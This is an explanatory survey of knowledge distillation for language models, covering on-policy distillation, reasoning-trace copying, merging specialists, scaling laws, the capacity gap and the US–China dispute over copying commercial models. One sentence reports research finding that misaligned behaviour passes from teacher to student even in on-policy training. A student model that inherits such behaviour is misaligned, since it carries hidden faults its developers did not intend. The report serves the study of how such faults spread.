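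The average of these scores, with the sign reversed, is the reverse KL. Over whole replies, reverse KL averages over text written by the student, while forward KL averages over text written by the teacher, so reverse KL fits naturally with training on the student's text. A developer who has the teacher's full list of probabilities for each token can also use forward KL on that text.

In on-policy distillation, the student can only learn from what it already sometimes writes, so developers usually fine-tune it on the teacher's text first. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a Thinking Machines Lab post by Kevin Lu that did much to popularise the method, explains that fine-tuning makes new tokens possible and training with reverse KL then selects among them.

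Lu also shows how the scores are distributed within a single reply. The student, a model with 4 billion parameters, was asked a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, where they melt. It treated the question as plain arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher most heavily penalized the tokens that began the phrases leading the student astray. It gave the wrong final answer almost no penalty, because that answer followed predictably from the reasoning before it. So the scores show where a reply departs from what the teacher would write, but they do not directly measure whether the answer is correct.

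The three methods differ in the access they require:

| Method | Who writes the replies | What the developer needs from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities on fixed text | People or the teacher | Probabilities for all or the likeliest next tokens |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | The teacher | Text only |
| On-policy distillation | The student | At least the probability of each token the student wrote |

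Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that misaligned behaviour can pass from teacher to student even in on-policy training, where the student writes all of its own training text. A later section covers such transfer.

### The 2023 experiments

Agarwal and colleagues combined these options in a method they called generalized knowledge distillation. Its loss is

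$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{fixed}}\big[D(T, S)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim S}\big[D(T, S)\big]$$

Here $D$ is any measure of the difference between the two models' probabilities, averaged over the tokens of a reply, and $\lambda$ is the fraction of replies that the student writes. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary matching on fixed text, and setting $\lambda = 1$ gives fully on-policy training.

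The teacher was a version of Google's T5 model with about 3 billion parameters, and the students had 77 million, 250 million and 800 million. The tasks were summarizing news articles, translating English into German and solving school arithmetic problems, and every student had already been fine-tuned on its task before distillation. Averaged over the three student sizes, on-policy distillation produced 2.1 times the improvement of standard distillation methods on summaries, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic.

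Training students on their own outputs also needed less data. The smallest student learned to summarise better this way from 5% of the articles, without human summaries, than by matching the teacher's probabilities on the full collection with human summaries. On arithmetic, students that trained only on their own solutions did better than those that trained on a fixed set of solutions or a mixture of the two.

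The best measure of divergence depended on the task. Reverse KL did much better than forward KL for following general instructions, while measures between the two did best for translation. For summarization, moving towards reverse KL improved quality but reduced variety when the student sampled its words at random, and made little difference when it always picked the most likely word.

*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) later found smaller differences between methods. It compared three ways of distilling Qwen and Llama models: fine-tuning on the teacher's text, reverse KL, and an even mixture of fixed and student-written text. Average scores on mathematics and common-sense questions did not differ significantly between the three, but scores on instruction following differed a lot. There, fine-tuning on the teacher's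 text gave no significant improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. The experiments limited texts to 256 tokens, so errors had little text over which to compound.

### Distilling reasoning traces

Reasoning models write a long series of steps, called a trace, before they answer. A student can learn from both the trace and the answer, using the procedure Kim and Rush used for translations.

The best-known teacher of this kind is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. According to Thinking Machines Lab, two older Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 55.5% and 69.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, after training on R1's replies to 800,000 prompts. A newer 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 86% after training on replies from an updated version of R1. These students learned from R1's written reasoning, without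 the training on graded problems that R1 had received.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) measures the value of the traces separately from that of the answers. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, a small model with openly available weights, and the teachers were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Training data | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
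| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The traces accounted for nearly all of the gain on arithmetic but added between one and five points on the harder problems, where most of the gain came from the questions and answers. The untuned model scored under 1% on school arithmetic, which is so low that it probably often failed to give its answer in the expected form. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning the format. The student learned less from summaries of the traces than from the full traces, but the summaries still helped, so a company that shows its users only summaries makes copying harder without preventing it.

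A student fine-tuned on another model's text may also pick up that model's style and confident tone without becoming as accurate about facts, according to earlier research cited by Thinking Machines Lab.

### From traces to on-policy training

In his main experiment, Lu first used trace distillation, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 400,000 prompts with replies from a larger reasoning model. This brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. From the trend, he estimated that reaching 70% by fine-tuning alone would take about 2 million prompts. On-policy distillation took the model from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts and far less computation. Lu did not run the larger fine-tuning, so the comparison depends on his extrapolation. But it agrees with results he quotes from the developers of Qwen3, who started from a similar student at 55.0% and reached 67.6% with reinforcement learning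 and 74.4% with on-policy distillation.

In reinforcement learning, the student also writes its own replies, but typically receives a single score for each whole reply, such as right or wrong. If it gets a long calculation wrong, that score doesn't identify the line that contained the mistake. On-policy distillation scores every token. To compare the two methods, Lu trained a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used the result as a teacher for the original model. The student matched the teacher in fewer than 10 training steps, whereas reinforcement learning had taken 70. He suggests that most of the effort in reinforcement learning goes into searching for a good strategy, and that distillation can skip the search because the teacher has already done it.

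In another test, the student trained on a single calculus question. It wrote 5,120 replies over 20 steps and roughly matched the teacher's score on AIME 2024. The distillation distribution was less narrow than one prompt suggests, because each reply took the student through thousands of different unfinished texts, and the teacher scored every one.

On-policy distillation can also restore behaviour that other training has damaged. Lu fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of 70% internal company documents and 30% chat. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score on following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. He then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, with general chat prompts unrelated to the documents. Instruction following recovered to 83%, and the score on the documents rose further, to 41%.

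Fine-tuning on the original model's text may not give the same result, though it seems easier. When Lu fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on replies it had just written, its ability to follow instructions declined at every practical learning rate. In theory the model had nothing to learn, since its text already matched its own probabilities on average. The decline may have occurred because each batch differs slightly from that average, so the first updates change the model a little. The remaining replies would then no longer match the model being trained, and the usual errors of training on another model's text may build up. In on-policy distillation, the student writes new replies after each update, and the teacher stays fixed.

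### Merging specialists in 2026

Several developers now use distillation to combine models. They train copies of one model with reinforcement learning, one on mathematics, another on programming and so on, and then distil these specialists into a single student. The student can be the same size as its teachers, so this is often self-distillation, and the student is no simpler than the teachers in any of the senses described earlier.

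Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, tested this at the Chinese company Xiaomi. They trained three copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as specialists, one each in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. The student started as another copy of the original model. It wrote a reply to each prompt, and the specialist for that subject scored its tokens. The table shows how much of the specialists' improvement over the starting model each method passed on, averaged over the three subjects.

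| Method | Share of the improvement kept |
|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning on all subjects at once | 88% |
| Adding up the specialists' changes to the weights | 86% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' text | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning on one subject after another | 78% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 33% |

Fine-tuning on the specialists' text worked well for following instructions, where the student slightly outperformed its teacher. In software engineering, it kept only 65% of the improvement. Those tasks involve up to 50 rounds of interaction and the longest texts in the experiment, so compounding errors should be most harmful there.

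Ma and colleagues then applied on-policy distillation to MiMo-V2-Flash, a Xiaomi model with 309 billion parameters. The student slightly outscored the relevant specialist on five of seven benchmarks. On AIME 2025, for instance, its score rose from 89.3% to 94.1%, compared with the specialist's 93.9%.

Distilling from a stronger teacher can produce a worse student. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with a much larger Qwen model that was better at mathematics, the student's score on AIME 2026 fell from 54.5% before distillation to 51.6% after it. With the original specialist, it had risen to 65.3%. The larger model's probabilities were initially much further from the student's, with a reverse KL of about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 for the specialist. The larger model therefore assigned low probability to much of the student's text, so it could penalise that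 text but gave little guidance on how to improve it. Lu found something similar on a smaller scale, when an 8-billion-parameter teacher worked slightly better for his student than one with 32 billion.

DeepSeek made the same change to its own training. Its earlier pipeline included a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed subjects, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes replacing that stage entirely with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists. The loss is a weighted sum of the reverse KL to each specialist,

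$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(S \,\|\, T_i)$$

where $T_i$ is the $i$-th specialist and $w_i$ is its weight.

Developers disagree about how much of the teacher's output to use. The simplest option is to use only the teacher's probability for the token that the student wrote. *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialists this way. But a single token gives a noisy estimate. In the table-leg example, student A's score is either +0.4 or −2.8, while the average is −0.68. DeepSeek found that this noise often made training unstable, so it compares the models' probabilities over the entire vocabulary. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists the same way. Storing 128,000 logits for every token would take too much memory, so DeepSeek stores the activations of each teacher's last layer and recomputes the logits from them when needed.

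A compromise is to compare only the $k$ most likely tokens. Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl* explains that these are the teacher's most likely tokens for forward KL and usually the student's for reverse KL. Ma and colleagues used the teacher's top 64 tokens with reverse KL, a combination that needs a correction. If $s$ and $t$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for one token, the token contributes $s \ln(s/t)$ to the loss. This is smallest when $s = t/e$, or about 37% of the teacher's probability, so the student could lower its loss by moving probability to tokens outside the list. Adding $t - s$ to each token's contribution moves the minimum to $s = t$.

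When the teachers were specialists similar to the student, the top-64 version kept 91% of the improvement and the single-token version kept 94%, so using the extra probabilities didn't help. With the larger, less similar mathematics teacher, the top-64 version collapsed after about 18 steps, and the student's score on AIME 2025 fell below 1%. The teacher's similarity to the student seems to have mattered more than how many of the teacher's probabilities the developers used.

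Fu, Huang and colleagues write that on-policy distillation has become increasingly common in training reasoning models, citing public reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5. Such detailed reports come mostly from developers that release their models' weights, so they may not reflect practice at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

It is still unclear whether on-policy distillation is worth the extra work. Developers can generate the teachers' text for fine-tuning once and reuse it, whereas on-policy distillation needs new replies throughout training. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) examines whether the reported advantages remain when the comparison is with carefully tuned fine-tuning. It also reports that merging the specialists' weights, without distillation, recovers their abilities about as well as distillation does, though less reliably in smaller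 models and when the specialists' abilities overlap. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that this depends heavily on the merging method, since their two ways of combining the same weights kept 86% and 33% of the improvement.

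## How much performance does the student keep, and at what cost?

A small student can match its teacher on a narrow task. In *DecisionRank* (2026), one student with 1.7 billion parameters learned to rank search results. Its score on a standard benchmark rose from 39.7 before training to 64.7, slightly above the 64.4 of its teacher, a general-purpose model with 31 billion parameters. Students keep less of a teacher's broad abilities, and they lose some of those abilities much more than others.

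### Teacher and student on the same tests

In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) distilled models within two families, Google's Gemma 3 (from 12 billion parameters to 4 billion) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (from 8 billion to 1.7 billion). The table gives accuracy in percent, before and after on-policy distillation with reverse KL. "Share" is the distilled student's accuracy divided by the teacher's.

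| Test | Gemma teacher | Gemma student | Share | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 78.6 | 68.9 → 70.5 | 90% | 83.7 | 74.4 → 74.0 | 88% |
| BigMath, level 4 | 63.9 | 41.3 → 49.5 | 77% | 62.5 | 52.6 → 50.2 | 80% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 52.8 | 34.4 → 39.2 | 74% | 65.5 | 29.7 → 45.7 | 70% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 24.0 | 17.5 → 16.8 | 70% | 32.1 | 13.5 → 19.7 | 61% |
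| BigMath, level 5 | 39.3 | 21.6 → 25.5 | 65% | 39.4 | 27.0 → 25.9 | 66% |

Scores fall most on hard mathematics and specialist knowledge, and least on everyday reasoning. These shares probably understate the difference, because guessing alone scores about 20% on CommonsenseQA and 10% on SuperGPQA. If we count only the points above guessing, the Gemma student keeps 86% of its teacher's score on CommonsenseQA and about half on SuperGPQA.

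The students could already do much of this before distillation. Distillation added 16 points to the Qwen student's score on MMLU-Pro but made it slightly worse at mathematics. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 students of six sizes on teachers' worked solutions, and most of the students then did worse on five mathematics tests than they had before. These models had already been trained extensively, and the teachers' solutions may have been worse than the original training data.

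A student can keep most of its teacher's performance even when its architecture is different. In *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026), students built partly from xLSTM layers, which need less memory for long texts, matched their 7- and 8-billion-parameter teachers on language understanding and came close on reasoning and text generation.

Test scores are a coarse measure, so researchers also compare losses. A language model's loss, or cross-entropy, is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave the actual next token. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 10%. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) compares teachers, distilled students, and models of the students' size trained without a teacher. For Qwen3, their losses were 3.34, 3.40 and 3.65 respectively, so distillation closed about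 four fifths of the gap between the model trained without a teacher and the teacher itself. For Pythia, an older family, the losses were 2.75, 2.85 and 2.87, and distillation closed only about a sixth of the gap.

### A scaling law for distillation

Developers would like to predict a student's loss before they pay to train it. For *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. The students started from random weights and trained only on the teachers' probabilities. This formula predicted their losses to within about 1%:

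$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

- $L_S$ is the student's loss on real text, and $L_T$ is the teacher's.
- $N_S$ is the number of parameters in the student, leaving out those that convert tokens into lists of numbers.
- $D_S$ is the number of tokens in the distillation text.
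- $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on $D_S$ tokens.
- The other letters are positive constants, which Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their results.

The first term is the teacher's own loss. The rest is the penalty for imperfect imitation, which shrinks towards zero as the student gets more parameters and more text. Since the penalty is always positive, the formula cannot describe the students in these experiments that outperformed their teachers.

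The teacher's size and training text affect the prediction only through $L_T$, so a small teacher with long training should be as useful as a large one with short training if their losses are equal. Experiments by Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, mostly support this. They trained 24 teachers and distilled each into a student with 1.7 billion parameters, using 50 billion tokens. Three teachers, ranging from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, had nearly equal losses. All three improved the student's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) by 3.0% to 3.3% compared with ordinary training. On text from other sources, the improvement varied more, from 5.4% to 7.6%.

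### When distillation beats ordinary training

For a fair comparison, both methods need the same amount of computation. Busbridge and colleagues estimate the full cost of distillation as

$$C \approx 3F(N_S)D_S + F(N_T)D_S + 3F(N_T)D_T$$

where $F(N)$ is the cost of running a model with $N$ parameters over one token, roughly $2N$ operations. The first term is the cost of training the student, the second of running the teacher over the student's text, and the third of training the teacher, which has $N_T$ parameters, on $D_T$ tokens. The factors of 3 arise because training on a token costs about three times as much as running the model on it.

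Suppose a developer distils a 7-billion-parameter teacher into a 1-billion-parameter student, using 100 billion tokens. Training the student takes about $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, and running the teacher takes $14 \times 10^{20}$. The same total would be enough to train the student without distillation on 330 billion tokens. If the developer also has to train the teacher, on 140 billion tokens, that adds $59 \times 10^{20}$ operations, which raises the equivalent to 1.3 trillion tokens.

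The scaling law shows when this is worth paying:

| Situation | Better method for the same compute |
|---|---|
| The teacher exists, or will have other uses, and the budget is modest | Distillation |
| The teacher exists, but the budget is very large | Ordinary training does at least as well |
| The developer must train a teacher for one student only | Ordinary training |

The larger the student, the more compute ordinary training needs to catch up with distillation. With unlimited text, ordinary training finds the best model that the student's size allows, and distillation matches it only with the ideal teacher. When the compute budget must cover training the teacher, running it, and training the student, the best teacher size grows with the budget only until the teacher is slightly larger than the student, because running a large teacher over every token takes a lot of compute. Beyond that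 point, extra compute should go toward training both models on more text, with the student's text growing faster than the teacher's.

These results concern loss on one collection of English web text, and useful skills may follow a different pattern. Lu and Liu found that distillation improved scores on tests and on other kinds of text more readily than it improved loss on the training distribution.

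### How much data the student has

Ordinary training does well in that comparison partly because it can use as much new text as the budget allows. Often there isn't enough data for that. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, trained a teacher on a full dataset, then gave students with the same architecture only part of it. On the photographs of CIFAR-100, the students reached these accuracies:

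| Share of the images | Trained on labels | Trained on the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 22.2% |
| 10% | 35.4% | 60.8% |
| 20% | 53.2% | 69.9% |
| 40% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| 100% | 74.4% | 76.5% |

A student trained with a teacher on 40% of the images did as well as one trained on all of them with labels. Lanzillotta and colleagues found across their image and text experiments that distillation needed roughly a third as much data as training on labels to reach the same performance. Its advantage was largest when the student had 5% to 30% of the teacher's data. As in Hinton and colleagues' speech experiment, the soft targets carried information from data the student never saw. Label smoothing added only about half a point at any dataset size.

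Distillation that needed less data didn't always need less computation. When the researchers distilled three teachers of different sizes into a small language model, two of the three runs used computation less efficiently than ordinary training, counting the computation needed to run the teacher.

The benefit also depends on how much the student already knows. Ramesh and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary fine-tuning on Qwen models that were already trained. On mathematics, distillation improved the 0.5-billion-parameter student by 10.4%, the 3-billion one by 5.4% and the 7-billion one by only 0.2%. The larger Qwen models could already do much of the mathematics. Busbridge and colleagues found that larger students were more likely to benefit, but their students started from random weights, and a larger network needs more text before ordinary training catches up with distillation.

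### Why a stronger teacher can produce a worse student

Researchers call this effect the capacity gap. Kajitsuka and colleagues list reports of it going back to 2016. According to Ramesh and colleagues, Mirzadeh and colleagues showed in 2020 that image-recognition students tended to get worse when the teacher's capacity was too far above theirs. Their remedy was a "teacher assistant", a network of intermediate size that learns from the teacher and then teaches the student.

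Language models show the same effect. Ramesh and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student improved more with a 7-billion-parameter teacher than with a 14-billion-parameter one. Across their mathematics experiments, the teacher's own score barely correlated with the student's improvement. Fine-tuning the teacher on the same kind of problem first mattered more, and students did up to 40% worse without it.

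*OpenThoughts* (2025), a project that builds open training data for reasoning models, similarly found that a lower-scoring teacher can produce better students. DeepSeek-R1 outscored QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, by 8% on a set of hard science questions and by 23% on an engineering entrance exam. But students trained on QwQ-32B's text outscored R1's students by 1.9% on programming and 2.6% on mathematics.

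In the scaling law, a better teacher lowers the first term but raises the penalty for imperfect imitation, since its probabilities are harder for the student to match. In an invented example, a teacher loss of 2.6 plus a penalty of 0.05 gives a student loss of 2.65. If the teacher's loss falls to 2.4 and the penalty grows to 0.15, the student's loss falls to 2.55. If the teacher's loss then falls to 2.2 but the penalty grows to 0.40, the student's loss rises to 2.60.

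The gap isn't only about size. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that giving the same student more training changes which teacher is best for it. Lu and Liu found that a teacher can be too strong even without being larger than the others, simply through longer training. Their table for teachers trained on 300 billion tokens shows the effect of size, with scores averaged over 15 tests:

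| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's accuracy | Student's improvement over ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 43.2% | 4.3% |
| 3.8 billion | 45.4% | 3.5% |
| 8.0 billion | 46.6% | 2.8% |

The student did best with a teacher its own size, but its accuracy differed by only about 0.6 percentage points between the best and worst of the three teachers. All three improved on the 40.1% accuracy the student reached with ordinary training. Even a teacher with 0.7 billion parameters and less training than the student improved the student's test scores by 1.3%, as long as most of the training signal came from the real text.

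Kajitsuka and colleagues doubt that the capacity gap is a major concern for developers. Earlier comparisons of reasoning teachers kept only the problems that both teachers solved, which discarded the stronger teacher's extra correct solutions. The researchers included those solutions and chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, signs of a capacity gap appeared in eight of the eleven tasks where distillation worked consistently. When the teachers differed in the length of their reasoning instead, signs appeared in only two of ten. If one teacher was much better at a task, its students were at least as good as the other's. Most of these results come from single training runs on small test sets, and eight of eleven is a large share. Still, the stronger teacher is a reasonable first choice when its lead is large.

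Multiple-choice tests may miss the effect of the teacher altogether. *MedPsy* (2026) describes three medical student models, each with 4 billion parameters, trained on the same 170,000 prompts with answers from different sources. Their average scores on closed questions differed by at most 0.41 points, but their scores on HealthBench, a test of open-ended medical answers, differed by 11 points.

### Distillation traps, and teachers that resist copying

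Zhan and colleagues looked for the causes of such failures by comparing teachers' and students' probabilities on mathematics, general knowledge and open-ended writing. They call the problems they found "distillation traps".

One trap is comparing the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Much of the KL divergence then comes from common tokens, such as "the" or a comma, in places where they are unlikely to appear, so the student is trained partly to match tiny, irrelevant probabilities. Another trap is using a loss that weights every token equally. In mathematics, the two models agree on most tokens and differ mainly at the few points where the reasoning could branch, so such a loss gives those points too little weight.

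Scoring only the token the student generated discards the teacher's probabilities for all other tokens. Estimating reverse KL from teacher-generated text is numerically unstable, and some estimates came out negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be.

The teacher can also be wrong. Zhan and colleagues took questions to which a student had written both correct and incorrect replies, and checked which kind the teacher gave higher probability to. On SuperGPQA, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher gave higher probability to the incorrect replies 60% of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter one did so 66% of the time. On-policy distillation would push the student towards those mistakes. On the mathematics problems, the rate was between 35% and 39%, and larger teachers were only slightly better.

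Zhan and colleagues then retrained teachers to make them easier or harder to copy. They used reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R_{\text{task}} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(T' \,\|\, T) + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(T' \,\|\, C)$$

Here $T'$ is the retrained teacher, $T$ is the original, and $C$ is a small model that stands in for the student. The first term rewards correct answers, and the second keeps the teacher close to its original behaviour. Setting $\eta = -1$ rewards the teacher for writing text that the small model finds likely, and $\eta = 1$ rewards it for writing text that the small model finds unlikely. These are the accuracies on BigMath level 4:

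| Model | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 63.9% | 62.5% |
| Its student | 49.5% | 50.2% |
| Student of the easy-to-copy teacher | 52.3% | 61.5% |
| Hard-to-copy teacher | 64.9% | 65.1% |
| Its student | 16.5% | 21.5% |

The hard-to-copy teachers kept their full performance, but their students performed far worse after distillation than before. Some of these students reached the right answer, started to check it, and then changed it to a wrong one. Given the same unfinished text, the teacher kept the right answer 89% to 95% of the time.

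It is less clear why the method works. Zhan and colleagues report that easy-to-copy teachers were closer to their students, but for Gemma the KL divergence per token rose slightly on three of four tests. The teacher favoured incorrect replies less often on all four tests for both model families, so that may matter more.

A company might use hard-to-copy models to protect its products, but the protection could be weaker in practice. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities, while someone copying a commercial chatbot usually gets only text and may filter out bad answers before training on it.

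### The dispute over copying commercial models

In a joint cybersecurity advisory published in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies, the companies had collected billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, often through intermediaries that hid who was asking. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they call this use of it malicious and say it is the core of the companies' development strategy. They advise American developers to subtly alter their models' replies to suspected copiers.

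Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February. According to a memo from Fudan University, the company claimed that three Chinese laboratories had used fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

The Chinese government rejected the September accusation. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral method used by developers everywhere, including in the US, and accused the US government of a double standard.

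Distillation is not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes talks in July at which Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In one 2024 project, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model.

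A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Some researchers outside China also think distillation's role is overstated. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, explains that developers mainly use other companies' outputs to fine-tune a model before reinforcement learning. As reinforcement learning has grown, that fine-tuning has contributed less to the final performance. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, which fits the evidence on the capacity gap. The agencies say that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too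 late to have had any effect.

The dates for DeepSeek have a similar problem. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. Only later versions could have learned from GPT-5.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils from other models, argues that losing access to American models would not hamper Chinese laboratories much, because they could pay experts to write out solutions, as American companies do. DeepSeek also trained one early reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, without any example solutions. This worked, though less efficiently, which is good evidence that a developer can build a reasoning model without copying one. We can't infer from it how much time and money copying saved, and no one has published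 a comparison of the same Chinese model trained with and without American outputs.

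## How closely does the student copy the teacher on the chosen inputs?

A student can score as well as its teacher and still give different answers. Suppose the student and teacher each classify 80 out of 100 photographs correctly. They agree on all 100 if they give the same wrong answers to the same 20, but on only 60 if their errors have no photograph in common.

Researchers usually measure fidelity in two ways. Top-1 agreement is the share of test inputs on which the student and the teacher have the same most probable answer:

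$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_j T_j(x_i)=\arg\max_j S_j(x_i)\Big]$$

Here $T_j(x_i)$ and $S_j(x_i)$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for answer $j$ on input $x_i$, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the top answers match and 0 if they don't. The other measure, average KL divergence, compares all the probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_j T_j(x_i)\log\frac{T_j(x_i)}{S_j(x_i)}$$

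Top-answer agreement and KL divergence can rank students differently. Suppose the teacher gives a photograph 51% for "cat" and 49% for "dog". A student that gives 99% and 1% has the same top answer but a KL divergence of 1.57, while one that gives 49% and 51% has a different top answer but a KL divergence under 0.001.

A high agreement score doesn't prove that the student copied the teacher. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three models, trained independently of one another, with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%, even though neither learned from the other. To allow for this, they also trained control students on a different teacher. If a control student agrees with the original teacher almost as often as the real student does, most of the agreement comes from both models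 being good at the task.

### A good copy and a poor one

Stanton and colleagues started with an easy case, distilling LeNet-5, a small image network, into a student with the same architecture. They trained the teacher on only 200 handwritten digits so that it would make plenty of mistakes, and it got about 85% of test images right. They then trained the student to copy it, using 60,000 digits and up to 698,000 further images of handwritten characters. With enough images, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of the test set and was about as accurate.

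They then tried ResNet-56, a network with 56 layers, on CIFAR-100 photographs. The student again had the same architecture as the teacher, and they again enlarged the distillation set, this time with synthetic images generated by another network. Agreement between student and teacher on test images rose as they added images but never reached 80%.

The results were similar on ImageNet and on IMDB film reviews, which the models had to classify as positive or negative. In each case the student was a single network with the same architecture as the networks in the teacher ensemble.

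| Task | Networks in the teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| Film reviews | 3 | 81.8% | 81.1% | 89.8% |
| Film reviews | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | 3 | 76.4% | 75.5% | 87.8% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |

Surprisingly, ensembles were easier to copy than single networks. Stanton and colleagues suggest that averaging several networks may smooth the probabilities of unlikely answers. They tried ensembles of up to 12 networks on CIFAR-100. The student's agreement with the ensemble kept rising as the ensemble grew, but the student's accuracy barely improved beyond four networks.

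### Why the copy falls short

The student's size can't explain these results, because a student with the same architecture as its teacher could match it perfectly by having the same weights. Doubling the student's depth raised agreement by three points at most. The choice of architecture doesn't explain them either, since agreement stayed below about 85% with VGG-16, an older design.

A student trained on too few images, or the wrong ones, may match the teacher on all of them and still differ on new ones. Stanton and colleagues tested this explanation using an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks as the teacher. With ordinary crops and flips at a temperature of 4, the student reached 84.5% agreement. They tried many other ways to vary the images, and the best, blending pairs of photographs, raised agreement only to 86%. Adding random noise or unrelated photographs of house numbers made the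 student worse on every measure. Control students that had learned from a different teacher often agreed with this teacher nearly as well.

They also tested whether reusing the teacher's training images was the problem. A ResNet-56 gives nearly all the probability to one class on images it trained on, so its outputs there may be a poor guide to its outputs on new ones. They split CIFAR-100 in half, trained the teachers on one half, and distilled them using either half or both. Students distilled on the half the teachers hadn't trained on copied the teacher more closely but were less accurate. Using both halves worked best, but agreement reached only about 85%.

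The remaining explanation was that training had failed to find a good copy, so Stanton and colleagues measured agreement on the images used for distillation. When these included 50,000 synthetic images, a student with the same architecture as its teacher agreed with it on only 95% of them. With rotated, upside-down or recoloured photographs, agreement was between 80% and 90%. With all three changes combined, agreement fell to 60% when the teacher was a single network.

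The researchers looked for the cause of the mismatch in a simpler case, distilling a 20-layer ResNet into another with the same architecture. They first replaced batch normalisation, which can make two networks with the same weights give different outputs. The student agreed with the teacher on 78.95% of the training images after 300 epochs and 83.3% after 5,000. Only about two percentage points of that gain came after epoch 1,000. Using a different optimiser, Adam, gave lower agreement.

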